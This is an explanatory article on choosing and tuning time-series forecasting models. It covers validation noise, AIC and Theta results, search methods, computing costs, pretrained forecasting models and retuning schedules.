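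Noise can also hide a better candidate. Suppose one of the ten has an expected error of 94 and the other nine have 100. If their validation errors are independent, the better candidate has the lowest validation error only 22% of the time. The chosen candidate's validation error averages 83.7, but its expected error on new data is 98.7. Compared with an error of 100, the apparent gain is about 16 units, while the expected gain on new data is a little over one. If the validation errors have a correlation of 0.9, the better candidate is chosen 64% of the time.

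### The cost of choosing wrongly

Cerqueira and colleagues (2021) measured this effect on 3,111 series, mostly daily series from the M4-Competition. They used the first 70% of each series to choose among 50 machine-learning models and the last 30% to determine which was actually best. They repeated the choice with ten validation schemes, including a single fixed origin, several forward-looking schemes and shuffled cross-validation.

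The schemes picked the best model for only 7% to 10% of the series, compared with 2% for a random choice. But the median increase in RMSE over the best model was small, between 0.28% and 0.58% depending on the scheme.

The increase was larger for shorter series, with a median between 1.19% and 2.25% for the 371 series with fewer than 1,000 observations. It also varied widely among these series. With a single fixed origin, the interquartile range was 5.77 percentage points, so some forecasters would have seen an increase far above the median.

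These figures probably overstate how much accuracy is lost by choosing the wrong model. The "best" model is the one with the lowest error on the test data, so part of its lead is also due to luck, and no forecaster could have reliably identified it in advance. For the same reason, a 10% success rate is less worrying than it sounds if several models are nearly tied.

On the other hand, even the shorter series had at least 500 observations in most cases, and the forecasts were for one step ahead. Validation errors are much noisier with five years of monthly data and an 18-month horizon. The study also measures only what was lost by choosing models imperfectly. It doesn't compare the chosen models with a sensible default, so it doesn't show how much the selection helped.

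### Extra parameters and changing conditions

When candidates differ in complexity, validation can favor those with too many parameters. The usual alternative is an information criterion, a score that combines the fit to the training data with a penalty for each parameter. Akaike's criterion (AIC) is twice the number of parameters minus twice the log-likelihood, and the lowest score is best. The Bayesian criterion (BIC) replaces the penalty of 2 per parameter with the logarithm of the number of observations, which is larger for all but the shortest series.

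*On the selection of forecasting models* (Inoue and Kilian, 2006) compares information criteria with choosing the model that has the lowest squared error in simulated out-of-sample forecasts. It shows that, for series whose behaviour is stable over time, using an information criterion can, under suitable conditions, lead to the best available model as data accumulate. Choosing by out-of-sample error always leaves some chance of selecting a model with too many parameters, which makes forecasts less accurate in finite samples.

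Costantini and Kunst (2018), in *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models*, explain that the model chosen by validation error depends on the size of the validation window. If the window stays at a fixed share of a growing history, choosing by validation error acts like AIC. A useless extra parameter improves the fit enough to overcome AIC's penalty about 16% of the time, however long the series is. If the window instead grows to cover nearly the whole history, validation eventually selects the true model, provided it is among the candidates.

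This problem can arise when the forecaster is deciding, for example, whether to add a trend, seasonal factors or more past values. It doesn't arise when the forecaster is only choosing a value of α or θ, because every candidate then has the same number of parameters. Extra parameters may also do little harm. Costantini and Kunst summarise earlier theory as showing that AIC roughly optimises prediction, while BIC finds the correct model but gives slightly larger forecast errors.

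Structural change, a lasting change in how the series behaves, is harder to deal with. Inoue and Kilian show that if the models don't account for it, both validation and information criteria may select a model with a higher expected squared error than the best available. For example, if a product's sales grew steadily for five years before its market became saturated, validation on the growth years favors a Theta forecast that continues most of the trend, and a penalty for extra parameters doesn't correct this.

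No check on past data can rule out such a change. Hewamalage and colleagues note that the selected model may continue to work if the distribution of the data doesn't change. The forecaster should therefore keep recording the errors of both the tuned value and the default once the tuned value is in use, and tune again if the tuned value is no longer more accurate.

### Fitting on all the data instead

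A forecaster can avoid validation noise by fitting the parameter on the whole history, but estimation noise remains. This approach uses every observation but relies on training errors, usually those of one-step-ahead forecasts.

*Exponential Smoothing Model Selection for Forecasting* compared three ways of choosing between simple, trend and seasonal exponential smoothing: picking the method with the lowest error on a withheld part of the series, always using the most general method, and using an information criterion. In simulations and on the M3 series, an information criterion was the best basis for automatic selection, but only if it was AIC.

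*On the disagreement of forecasting model selection criteria*, the M4 study that found simple training errors effective, also found that the criteria often disagreed. In-sample measures, information criteria and cross-validation can favor models of different complexity, which may reduce accuracy. So if validation and AIC select different exponential smoothing models for one series, that is normal and doesn't necessarily indicate a mistake.

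The Theta method allows a more direct comparison. In their 2016 article, Fiorucci and colleagues fitted θ to the whole history by minimising squared one-step errors. They did this for two models. In the static model, the straight line comes from the full history. In the dynamic model, the line is recalculated every period from the data up to that point. The sMAPE scores on the M3 series were:

| Straight line | θ fixed at 2 | θ fitted |
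|---|---|---|
| Static | 13.06 | 13.21 |
| Dynamic | 13.04 | **12.90** |

Fitting θ improved the dynamic model by 0.14 points and worsened the static one by 0.15. The dynamic line alone made almost no difference.

The Dynamic Optimised Theta Model, the dynamic model with a fitted θ, did about as well as tuning on a validation window. It scored 12.90, while the eight window set-ups that Fioruci and colleagues tried with sAPE in 2015 scored between 12.85 and 13.07. Its gain over the standard method was also close to the average gain of those set-ups. A similar improvement is therefore possible without holding data back.

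The static model is the closer match to the validation-tuned method because both use the same forecasting formula. Validation did better on sMAPE in this comparison, as all eight set-ups had lower errors than the classic method, whereas fitting θ to the whole history raised the error. With θ fitted this way, sMAPE rose only for the monthly series, from 13.85 to 14.11, and fell for the yearly, quarterly and other series. Fitting θ also lowered the static model's overall MASE from 1.16 to 1.14, so a few large percentage errors may explain the worse sMAPE.

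Leakage may explain why the static model gained less than the dynamic one. The static model's straight line uses the full history, so each one-step forecast made during fitting already reflects later observations. This can make the trend look more reliable than it was at the time, which distorts the choice of θ. The dynamic model's line uses only earlier data. Consistent with this explanation, the dynamic model's MASE was 3.44% lower in the half of the series where the two models' θ values differed most. The difference was only 0.39% in the other half.

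The 2016 results also suggest when tuning is likely to improve accuracy. Compared with fixing θ at 2, fitting it made the dynamic model's MASE 0.12% worse when the fitted value was 2 or less, which was the case for 58% of the series, but 9.94% better when the fitted value was above 3. Most of the gain came from series with a trend. Among yearly series, fitting θ reduced MASE by 10.21% for those with a trend and raised it by 0.64% for those without.

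### Checks on a single choice

A plot of the validation loss against the parameter shows whether the chosen value is clearly better than its neighbours. In the shop example from the first section, the lowest total absolute error was at α = 0.2, the edge of the grid, so the forecaster should try lower values too. A finer set of values gives:

| α | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
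| Total AE | 29.6 | **22.0** | 24.4 | 28.4 | 32.0 | 40.4 |

The minimum is now inside the grid, and the loss rises steadily on both sides. An isolated dip would be suspicious, because neighbouring values of α give similar forecasts and should have similar errors. Where the loss is flat, the exact value of α hardly matters.

A value chosen from a smooth curve can still be unreliable. Every point on the curve comes from the same four weeks, so unusual sales in those weeks can shift the whole curve. Moving the origin by one week reversed the ranking of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

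The forecaster can test for this by leaving out one held-out period at a time and adding up the losses again, which requires no new forecasts. With squared error, the shop's best value among the original three is 0.5, but only because of week 12. Without that week, the best value is 0.2, which has a total squared error of 2, compared with 110 for α = 0.5.

With several origins, the forecaster can also find the best value at each one, or compare the earlier origins with the later ones. The length of the training data can also matter. In *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, Inoue and Rossi (2011) propose evaluating forecasting models over a wide range of estimation windows. A forecaster using a sliding window can do the same informally by repeating the tuning with, say, three, four and five years of data.

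Jumps in the parameter matter only if they change the forecasts. In the Theta method, moving θ from 4.5 to 5 hardly changes the trend's share of the forecast, while moving it from 1 to 2 raises that share from zero to half. It is therefore better to compare the forecasts than the parameter values, including when two losses select different values. If the forecasts differ by 1% and typical errors are 13%, the disagreement is unimportant.

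Forecasters should also compare the tuned value with the default and with the naive forecast, which repeats the last observed value. Tuning can improve a method and still leave it worse than the naive forecast. According to *Foresight* (2025), a journal for forecasting practitioners, surprisingly few participants in the 2024 VN1 forecasting competition beat the naive forecast.

To check whether the tuned value beats the default, the forecaster can subtract its error from the default's in each block of held-out periods. Suppose the tuned value leads by 9, −2, 6, 1, 8 and 2 units in six non-overlapping blocks. The average lead is 4 and its standard error is about 1.8 (the standard deviation of the six leads divided by the square root of six), so the average is about 2.3 standard errors above zero. Subtracting the errors removes the luck that both values share. Overlapping forecasts also share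 errors, so treating them as independent would make the standard error too small.

### Using the test period

Schötz, White and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning for Predicting Chaotic Systems*, used different series for tuning and testing. Chaotic systems need this separation because small differences in the starting conditions lead to very different outcomes, and forecast errors typically grow exponentially. A parameter value can therefore do well on one series by chance.

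For three versions of the Lorenz system, a chaotic model, each method was tuned on 10 series and tested on 100 others. For a larger collection of 133 systems, there was only one series per system for tuning and another for testing. Each tuned value in the larger collection therefore relied on very little evidence, but averaging the test results over all the systems still allowed a fair comparison of methods.

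Schötz and colleagues also tried more parameter combinations for methods that took little compute. With more combinations, the lowest validation error understates the error on new data by more, so comparing validation errors would have favored these methods. The separate test data removed this advantage. Well-tuned simple methods, and even some untuned baselines, still often beat large neural networks.

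Comparing the tuned value with the default helps to interpret a test result. Suppose the tuned value has an error of 85 in validation and 108 in testing. The increase could mean that the low validation error was luck or that the test period was harder to forecast. If the default's error rose from 100 to 110, the test period was somewhat harder, but the tuned value's lead also shrank from 15 to 2, so most of that lead was probably luck.

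A test period on a single series is too noisy to confirm a small gain, though it can reveal a badly wrong choice. In the earlier example with ten candidates, the real gain was just over one unit, while each measured error had a standard deviation of 10. A company with many similar products can test the gain more reliably by comparing the tuned values with the default across all of them. If the forecaster resumes tuning after a disappointing test result, the test period becomes another validation window, and only later data can give an unbiased estimate.

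### Making the choice more reliable

The most direct remedy is to use more forecast origins. In the experiment by Cerqueira and colleagues, a single fixed origin had the highest median loss in forecasting performance, at 0.58%, while the other nine schemes had between 0.28% and 0.36%. For the shorter series, the loss fell by more percentage points, from 2.25% to between 1.19% and 1.76%. Using more origins within the last h periods also slightly reduced the error in the Theta study.

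One bad origin can still dominate the total. Cerqueira and colleagues therefore also tried ranking the models at each split and averaging the ranks instead of the errors. The results were similar overall, with a slight advantage for ranks on the shorter series. Ranks ignore the size of each error, so they are a poor choice if the forecaster most needs to avoid occasional large misses.

A coarse grid compares fewer values, so there are fewer chances for one to score best by luck. This benefit is modest if a finer grid would only add values between similar candidates, but in that case the finer grid would also help little. The 2015 Theta study didn't compare its nine values of θ with a finer grid, so it doesn't measure the effect.

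A grid also avoids errors in numerical optimisation, which can be large. In the 2016 article, the static Theta model with a fitted θ is mathematically equivalent to SES with a fitted drift, but the Theta model had an sMAPE of 13.21 and SES with drift had 13.98. Fiorucci and colleagues attribute the gap to different starting values, search steps and parameter limits. The gap is about three times the largest gain from tuning in the 2015 study.

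Another remedy is to keep the default unless another value clearly beats it. If the default and nine alternatives are equally good, choosing the value with the lowest error replaces the default 90% of the time. Requiring the alternative to win by at least one standard error of the difference reduces this to about 52%, and requiring two reduces it to about 12%. But a strict rule also rejects real improvements. In the example where one candidate is better by 6 units and the correlation is 0.9, that candidate beats the default by two standard errors only about a quarter of the time.

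Costantini and Kunst tested this trade-off in simulations. The simpler model predicted each value from the previous one, and the more complex model also used the previous error. They compared the models' squared error over the second half of the series and either chose the model with the lower error or chose the complex model only if its lead was statistically significant. With 50 observations, a properly calibrated significance test improved forecasts when the simpler model was correct or nearly so. With 100 observations, it helped in fewer cases.

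The published version of the study, Costantini and Kunst (2020), covered a wider range of simulations and found that choosing the method with the lowest error, without a significance test, worked best in many cases. So the usual 5% significance level is generally too strict for choosing a forecast. Preferring the default makes most sense when the series is short and the default has already worked well on similar series.

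When the evidence doesn't show which of two or three good candidates is best, the forecaster can average their forecasts. Under absolute or squared error, the total error of the averaged forecast is never higher than the average of the candidates' total errors. In the shop example, α = 0.2 and α = 0.5 give forecasts of 105 and 111, which average 108. The total absolute error of this forecast is 26, compared with 22 and 32 for the two candidates. Its total squared error is 318, compared with 402 and 306. Averaging gives up the chance of picking the best candidate but avoids the worse result under either loss. The guarantee doesn't extend to sAPE, because its penalty levels off as a forecast rises further above the actual value.

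*Foresight* reports that combinations of models performed well in the VN1 competition. This only indirectly supports averaging forecasts from several values of one parameter, because those forecasts tend to share the same mistakes, which averaging can't cancel. With a single smoothing parameter, choosing a value in the middle of the flat part of the loss curve gives nearly the same result as averaging. For the shop, α = 0.35 gives a forecast of 108.2.

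## Deciding how much computing to spend

Using more forecast origins makes the chosen value more reliable but requires more model fits. The extra computing time hardly matters for a few dozen series and a method as fast as SES, but a retailer with 100,000 products has to plan for it.

### The cost of a tuning run

If the forecaster refits the method for every candidate value at every origin, the total time is

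$$\text{time} = N\,(C\,p + 1)\,t$$

where N is the number of series, C the number of candidate values, p the number of origins and t the time for one fit. The 1 is the final refit on the whole history. With 100,000 series, 9 candidates and 18 origins, tuning takes 16.2 million fits, and the final refits add 100,000. With one origin, tuning takes 0.9 million fits and the refits are the same.

In the Theta study, one fit took about 0.003 seconds. At that speed, the 18-origin run would take about 14 hours and the one-origin run about 50 minutes. At one second per fit, the same runs would take about 4,500 and 280 hours. Splitting the work across many processors shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total processor time.

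Each extra parameter multiplies the size of the grid. The Holt–Winters method, which adds a trend and seasonal factors to SES, has three smoothing parameters. With nine values for each, two parameters give 81 combinations and three give 729. Testing them all at 18 origins takes 146 million fits for two parameters and 1.3 billion for three.

A forecaster can avoid some of these fits. With a fixed α and starting level, one pass of SES through the data gives the forecast from every origin, so 18 origins take little more computing than one. A forecaster who wants a single value for a group of similar series can also tune it on a sample. Tuning on 1,000 of the 100,000 series with 18 origins takes 162,000 fits.

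### Ways to search

A full grid, which tries every combination, is easy to run in parallel and lets the forecaster inspect the whole loss curve. The step size determines how much computing the grid requires. SAP's *Parameter Optimization*, a help page from the business-software company, offers steps of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for smoothing parameters. With three parameters, each starting at 0.1 and going no higher than 0.9, these steps give 729, 125 and 27 combinations respectively.

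A coarse-to-fine search starts with wide steps and then uses smaller ones around the best value. Finding α to two decimals with a full grid from 0.01 to 0.99 takes 99 candidates. A grid with steps of 0.1 takes nine, and trying the 18 other values within 0.09 of the best one brings the total to 27. With three parameters, the full grid takes 970,299 candidates, compared with 7,587 for the coarse-to-fine search.

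The procedure in SAP's *Optimization of Smoothing Factors for Exponential Smoothing* also starts with a grid but continues with a Hooke–Jeeves search. This method tries a step up and a step down in each parameter, keeps moving in any direction that helps, and shortens the steps when none does. SAP warns that the search can end at a local minimum, a combination of values that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall.

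In gradient-based search, the slope of the loss determines which value to try next. In the shop example, with a starting level of 100, the forecast for weeks 9 to 12 is 100 + 27α − 10α². At α = 0.5 the total squared error is 306 and increases with α, so the best α must be lower. Newton's method, which also uses the curvature to set the size of each step, moves to 0.437 and then to 0.443, where the total reaches its minimum of 302. Two steps locate the minimum to three decimals, but the loss is only 1.3% lower than at the grid value of 0.5. If there is no formula for the slope, the software can estimate it by changing each parameter slightly and refitting, which requires at least one extra fit per parameter at every step.

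Random search tries combinations drawn at random. Each draw has a 5% chance of being among the best 5% of combinations, so 60 draws have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, however many parameters there are. This makes random search useful for models with many parameters, such as boosted trees and neural networks. In an example from Soeseno and colleagues, ten hyperparameters with three values each, combined with 40 sets of input variables, give about 2.4 million configurations. Random search also wastes fewer trials on parameters that hardly matter. A nine-point grid over two parameters tests only three values of each, while nine random draws test nine. But if good combinations are rare, even the best 5% may include mediocre ones.

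Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to choose the next trial:

1. Measure the validation loss for a few random combinations.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts the loss of untried combinations and how uncertain each prediction is.
3. Try a combination with a low predicted loss, a very uncertain one, or a compromise between the two.
4. Update the model and repeat until the budget runs out.

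This is worthwhile when a fit takes minutes. For SES, choosing the next candidate could take longer than trying it.

Early elimination drops weak candidates before they have used their full share of computing. With 16 candidates, the forecaster tests all of them from one origin and keeps the best eight. The forecaster then tests those eight from two more origins and keeps four, tests those four from another four origins and keeps two, and compares the last two from eight more. Each round takes 16 fits, so the total is 64, compared with 240 for testing all 16 candidates from all 15 origins. The weakness is that the first round eliminates half the candidates based on one origin. If each candidate is a value shared across many series, it is safer to start with a sample of series and several origins.

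For one or two smoothing parameters, a coarse grid with one round of refinement is usually enough. Random or Bayesian search makes more sense with five or more parameters.

### Losses that suit a gradient search

Squared error, the squared log ratio and most likelihoods are smooth, and their slope shrinks towards zero near the minimum. According to SAS's *Smoothing Weights*, the company's software uses the curvature (the second derivatives) of the total squared one-step error to calculate standard errors for smoothing parameters. A large standard error means that the data don't determine α precisely.

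Absolute error, APE, sAPE and the quantile loss have a kink wherever the forecast equals the actual value. In the shop example, the total absolute error is 22 for every α from 0.2 to 0.244. Just above 0.244, its slope jumps from zero to about 44. Because the slope doesn't shrink gradually to zero near the minimum, a gradient search with fixed steps can jump back and forth across it. One remedy is to replace the kink with a small curve, as the Huber loss does for absolute error, and another is to use a method that needs no slopes, such as Hooke–Jeeves. sAPE also levels off when forecasts are far too high, so its slope there is small and gives a gradient search little guidance.

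Gradients don't help when the loss is a simulated service level, which stays flat and then jumps as the parameters change. They also don't exist for discrete choices, such as how many past values a model uses or whether to adjust for seasonality. A grid or random search works in both cases. Even a smooth loss can have several local minima, so a gradient search should start from more than one point.

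### How much accuracy a cheaper search gives up

*Forecasting for big data* (Nikolopoulos and Petropoulos, 2018) compared optimal parameters with deliberately suboptimal ones. For SES, according to the summary in *Wielding Occam's razor* (Petropoulos, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2021), a less thorough search for α gave average accuracy statistically indistinguishable from that of a full optimisation.

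This fits the flat loss curve of SES described earlier. If the best α is 0.25, a grid value of 0.3 raises the expected squared error by only 0.5%. A very coarse grid can do more harm. If the best α is 0.2 and the grid offers only 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, the increase is at least 5%.

Petropoulos and colleagues also tested whether forecasters can leave out whole models. They used 50,045 monthly series from the M, M3 and M4 competitions and forecast 18 months ahead. For exponential smoothing and ARIMA, they used a version of AIC to choose a model for each series, so they had to fit each model only once. The "order" of an ARIMA model here is the number of past values and past errors it uses, including seasonal ones.

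| Models considered | Number | MASE | Seconds per series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing, all | 19 | 1.046 | 1.268 |
| Exponential smoothing, no multiplicative trends | 15 | 0.947 | 0.797 |
| Exponential smoothing, reduced set | 8 | 0.942 | 0.365 |
| ARIMA, order up to 2 | 15 | 0.938 | 0.144 |
| ARIMA, order up to 4 | 70 | 0.931 | 4.281 |
| ARIMA, order up to 8 | 495 | 0.941 | 255.347 |
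| Boosted trees (LightGBM) | 240 settings | 0.921 | 7.724 |

Cutting exponential smoothing from 19 models to eight lowered the error by 10%, but nearly all of the improvement came from dropping multiplicative trends, which can produce explosive forecasts. The R software in the study already leaves these out by default. Compared with that default, the reduced set takes less than half the time and is about equally accurate. For ARIMA, raising the order from 2 to 4 improved MASE by 0.7% but took 30 times as much computing, and raising it to 8 made the forecasts worse. The 15 small ARIMA models were faster and slightly more accurate than the reduced exponential smoothing set, but their prediction intervals were worse.

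The boosted trees had the lowest error, and they might have done even better with a different grid. Three of the four chosen settings were the largest values tested, which suggests that the grid was too narrow. Testing a wider range for those settings would probably have been a better use of computing than testing smaller steps. The validation window also had only one observation per series.

On daily Walmart sales, the more complex models took longer and were no more accurate. A combination of boosted-tree models had an RMSSE of 0.717 and took 0.71 seconds per series. Six exponential smoothing models scored 0.713 in 0.60 seconds, and a reduced set of four scored 0.714 in 0.42 seconds. These results are averages over 13 successive four-week test periods, so they don't depend on one unusual month.

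For neural networks, the search for good settings can take far longer than training the final model. *ML-IAM v1.0* (2026) reports tuning times for models that imitate climate-economy simulations, a related task. For XGBoost, a boosted-tree program, the search took 6.1 minutes and final training took 51 seconds. The search and final training took 7.6 hours and 17.5 minutes for an LSTM network, and 320 hours and 17.6 hours for a larger network called TFT. Across the three models, the search took 7 to 26 times as long as final training.

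### Pretrained models instead of tuning

A pretrained forecasting model is a large neural network already trained on many series. Given the history of a new series, it produces a forecast without estimating any parameters for that series. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) calls this zero-shot forecasting. The user does no tuning and only has to compute one forecast per series.

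In *How Good Are Time-Series Foundation Models for Pedestrian Crowd Count Forecasting?* (2026), Amazon's Chronos-2 took about 115 milliseconds per forecast and used 875 megabytes of memory. At that speed, 100,000 forecasts made one at a time would take about 3.2 hours. The models trained for the task took between 21 and 781 seconds to fit.

*FETS Benchmark* (Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest direct comparison with tuned models. It covers 54 energy datasets, with forecasts mostly one to three days ahead. The researchers selected input variables for XGBoost and a random forest, another tree-based method, and tuned both by Bayesian optimisation, with 250 trials for each quantile. They did not tune Chronos-2. The error below is the RMSE divided by the average size of the actual values.

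| Model | Median error |
|---|---|
| Chronos-2, with weather and calendar data | 0.472 |
| Chronos-2, history only | 0.573 |
| Chronos-2, further trained on each dataset | 0.599 |
| XGBoost, tuned | 0.611 |
| Random forest, tuned | 0.696 |

When both models used the extra data, Chronos-2 had a 23% lower median error than tuned XGBoost. Obermeier and colleagues report that the pretrained models needed hardware comparable to that of the tree-based models. But the tuning may not have been good, even with 250 trials. The search used at most the last 5,000 time steps of the training data, with a fifth of those for validation, or about ten days of 15-minute data. A longer window with several forecast origins might have narrowed the gap.

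*Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) found a similar advantage in accuracy and time. Chronos-2 estimated the most accurate distributions seven days ahead, and needed 8.5 seconds on a graphics processor to forecast from all 48 origins. Automatic exponential smoothing took 4.6 minutes and automatic ARIMA 17 minutes. Boosted trees and similar models took under two minutes each, plus two to three minutes of tuning.

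Pretrained models are not always more accurate than methods that need less computing. In *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, Jerome and Simon (2026) compared six pretrained models with four such methods on 30 datasets. With all the training data available, the best pretrained model beat the best of the other four methods on 18 datasets and lost on 12. On a series made by averaging monthly M3 series, ARIMA had a MASE of 0.60 and the best pretrained model 2.06. The comparison probably favors the pretrained models, because Jerome and Simon did not tune the other methods and fitted exponential smoothing and ARIMA on at most 200 observations. They also left out the pretrained model Chronos-2, which may have had the opposite effect.

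Fine-tuning, or further training on the user's own data, adds back some of the computing that a pretrained model saves. Laglil, Pracca and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, found that it consistently improved accuracy. Jerome and Simon found that a light form of fine-tuning reduced errors by more than 5% on three datasets but increased them by more than 5% on 11, with the worst results on short series. They used one fixed learning rate, so a forecaster might do better by tuning it, but that would take more computing.

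Even without fine-tuning, the forecaster has to choose how much history to supply. In *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), the error of Google's TimesFM fell from 36% with 180 past values to 21% with 1,260, then rose to 22.5% with 2,460. The loss function also still matters, because the forecaster has to choose between the mean and the median of the estimated distribution.

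A pretrained model is therefore worth testing on the same validation window as the other candidates. Its training data may have included some public benchmark series, so the company's own recent data give a fairer test.

### A stopping rule

Let V be the yearly value of reducing the error by one percentage point, Δ the expected reduction from the next refinement, K its extra cost each time the forecaster tunes, and r the number of tunings per year. The refinement is worthwhile if

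$$V\,\Delta > r\,K$$

Suppose forecast errors of 13% cost a company 1.3 million dollars a year in surplus stock and lost sales, and this cost is proportional to the error. One percentage point is then worth 100,000 dollars a year. In the Theta study, going from set-up (c) to the full rolling origin (d) lowered the error by 0.03 points, which would be worth 3,000 dollars. It took about 84 more fits per series, or 8.4 million for 100,000 series. At 5 cents per processor-hour, the price that Petropoulos and colleagues use, the extra cost is:

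| Time per fit | Processor-hours | Cost per tuning | Cost per year, tuning monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 seconds | 7 | $0.35 | $4 |
| 1 second | 2,333 | $117 | $1,400 |
| 1 minute | 140,000 | $7,000 | $84,000 |

For a fast method, the extra computing costs almost nothing, so the main constraints are the deadline for the forecasts and the analyst's time. But if each fit takes one minute, the refinement isn't worth its cost, even if it is done only once a year.

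Δ is the hardest number to estimate. The forecaster can run both set-ups on a sample of series and compare their errors on later data. If the difference in error has a standard deviation of 2 points across series, and the series are independent, a sample of 1,000 gives a standard error of 0.06 points. The sample would need about 18,000 series for a gain of 0.03 points to equal two standard errors. If the gain is too small to measure, the simpler set-up is sensible unless the extra computing is practically free. V is also uncertain, because small gains in accuracy don't always improve a retailer's operations, as Petropoulos and colleagues note.

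The same rule can justify spending more. For a retailer of Walmart's size, with a billion combinations of product and shop, Petropoulos and colleagues estimate that the reduced exponential smoothing set would save 135,200 dollars a year if forecasts are weekly. The reduced set raised the error by about 0.14%, so the larger set is worth paying for if a 1% lower error is worth more than about 970,000 dollars a year, or 194 dollars for each of 5,000 shops. That threshold seems low, although the difference in error is so small that rounding could account for much of it.

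### How often to retune

Refitting and retuning can follow different schedules. With 9 candidate values and 18 origins, tuning a series takes 162 fits, while refitting it with the chosen value takes one. Tuning once a year and refitting every month takes 174 fits per series a year, compared with 1,956 for doing both every month.

The available evidence is about refitting. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (Zanotti, 2025) found that the accuracy of models trained on many series at once stayed stable when they were retrained much less often. Moving from continuous to monthly retraining cut computing time by about 75%. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) found that models fitted to each series separately are less suited to infrequent retraining. For SES or Theta, it is therefore better to save computing time on tuning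 than on refitting, which is fast anyway.

A fixed schedule can miss a sudden change, so the alternative is to refit when a statistical test detects that recent data differ from older data. In *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (2026), such a test triggered 149 refits between 2021 and 2024, or about one every ten days. For one version of XGBoost, the refitting took half as long as making the forecasts. Tuning that often would take much more computing, and a change in the data doesn't necessarily change the best parameter value.

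A more direct guide is how much the chosen value changes with retuning. The forecaster can retune a sample of series every quarter and compare the forecasts from the old and new values. If the forecasts are nearly the same, the forecaster can wait six months before the next check. If they differ enough to affect decisions, and the new value also does better on data that neither tuning used, it is time to retune all the series and check again sooner.
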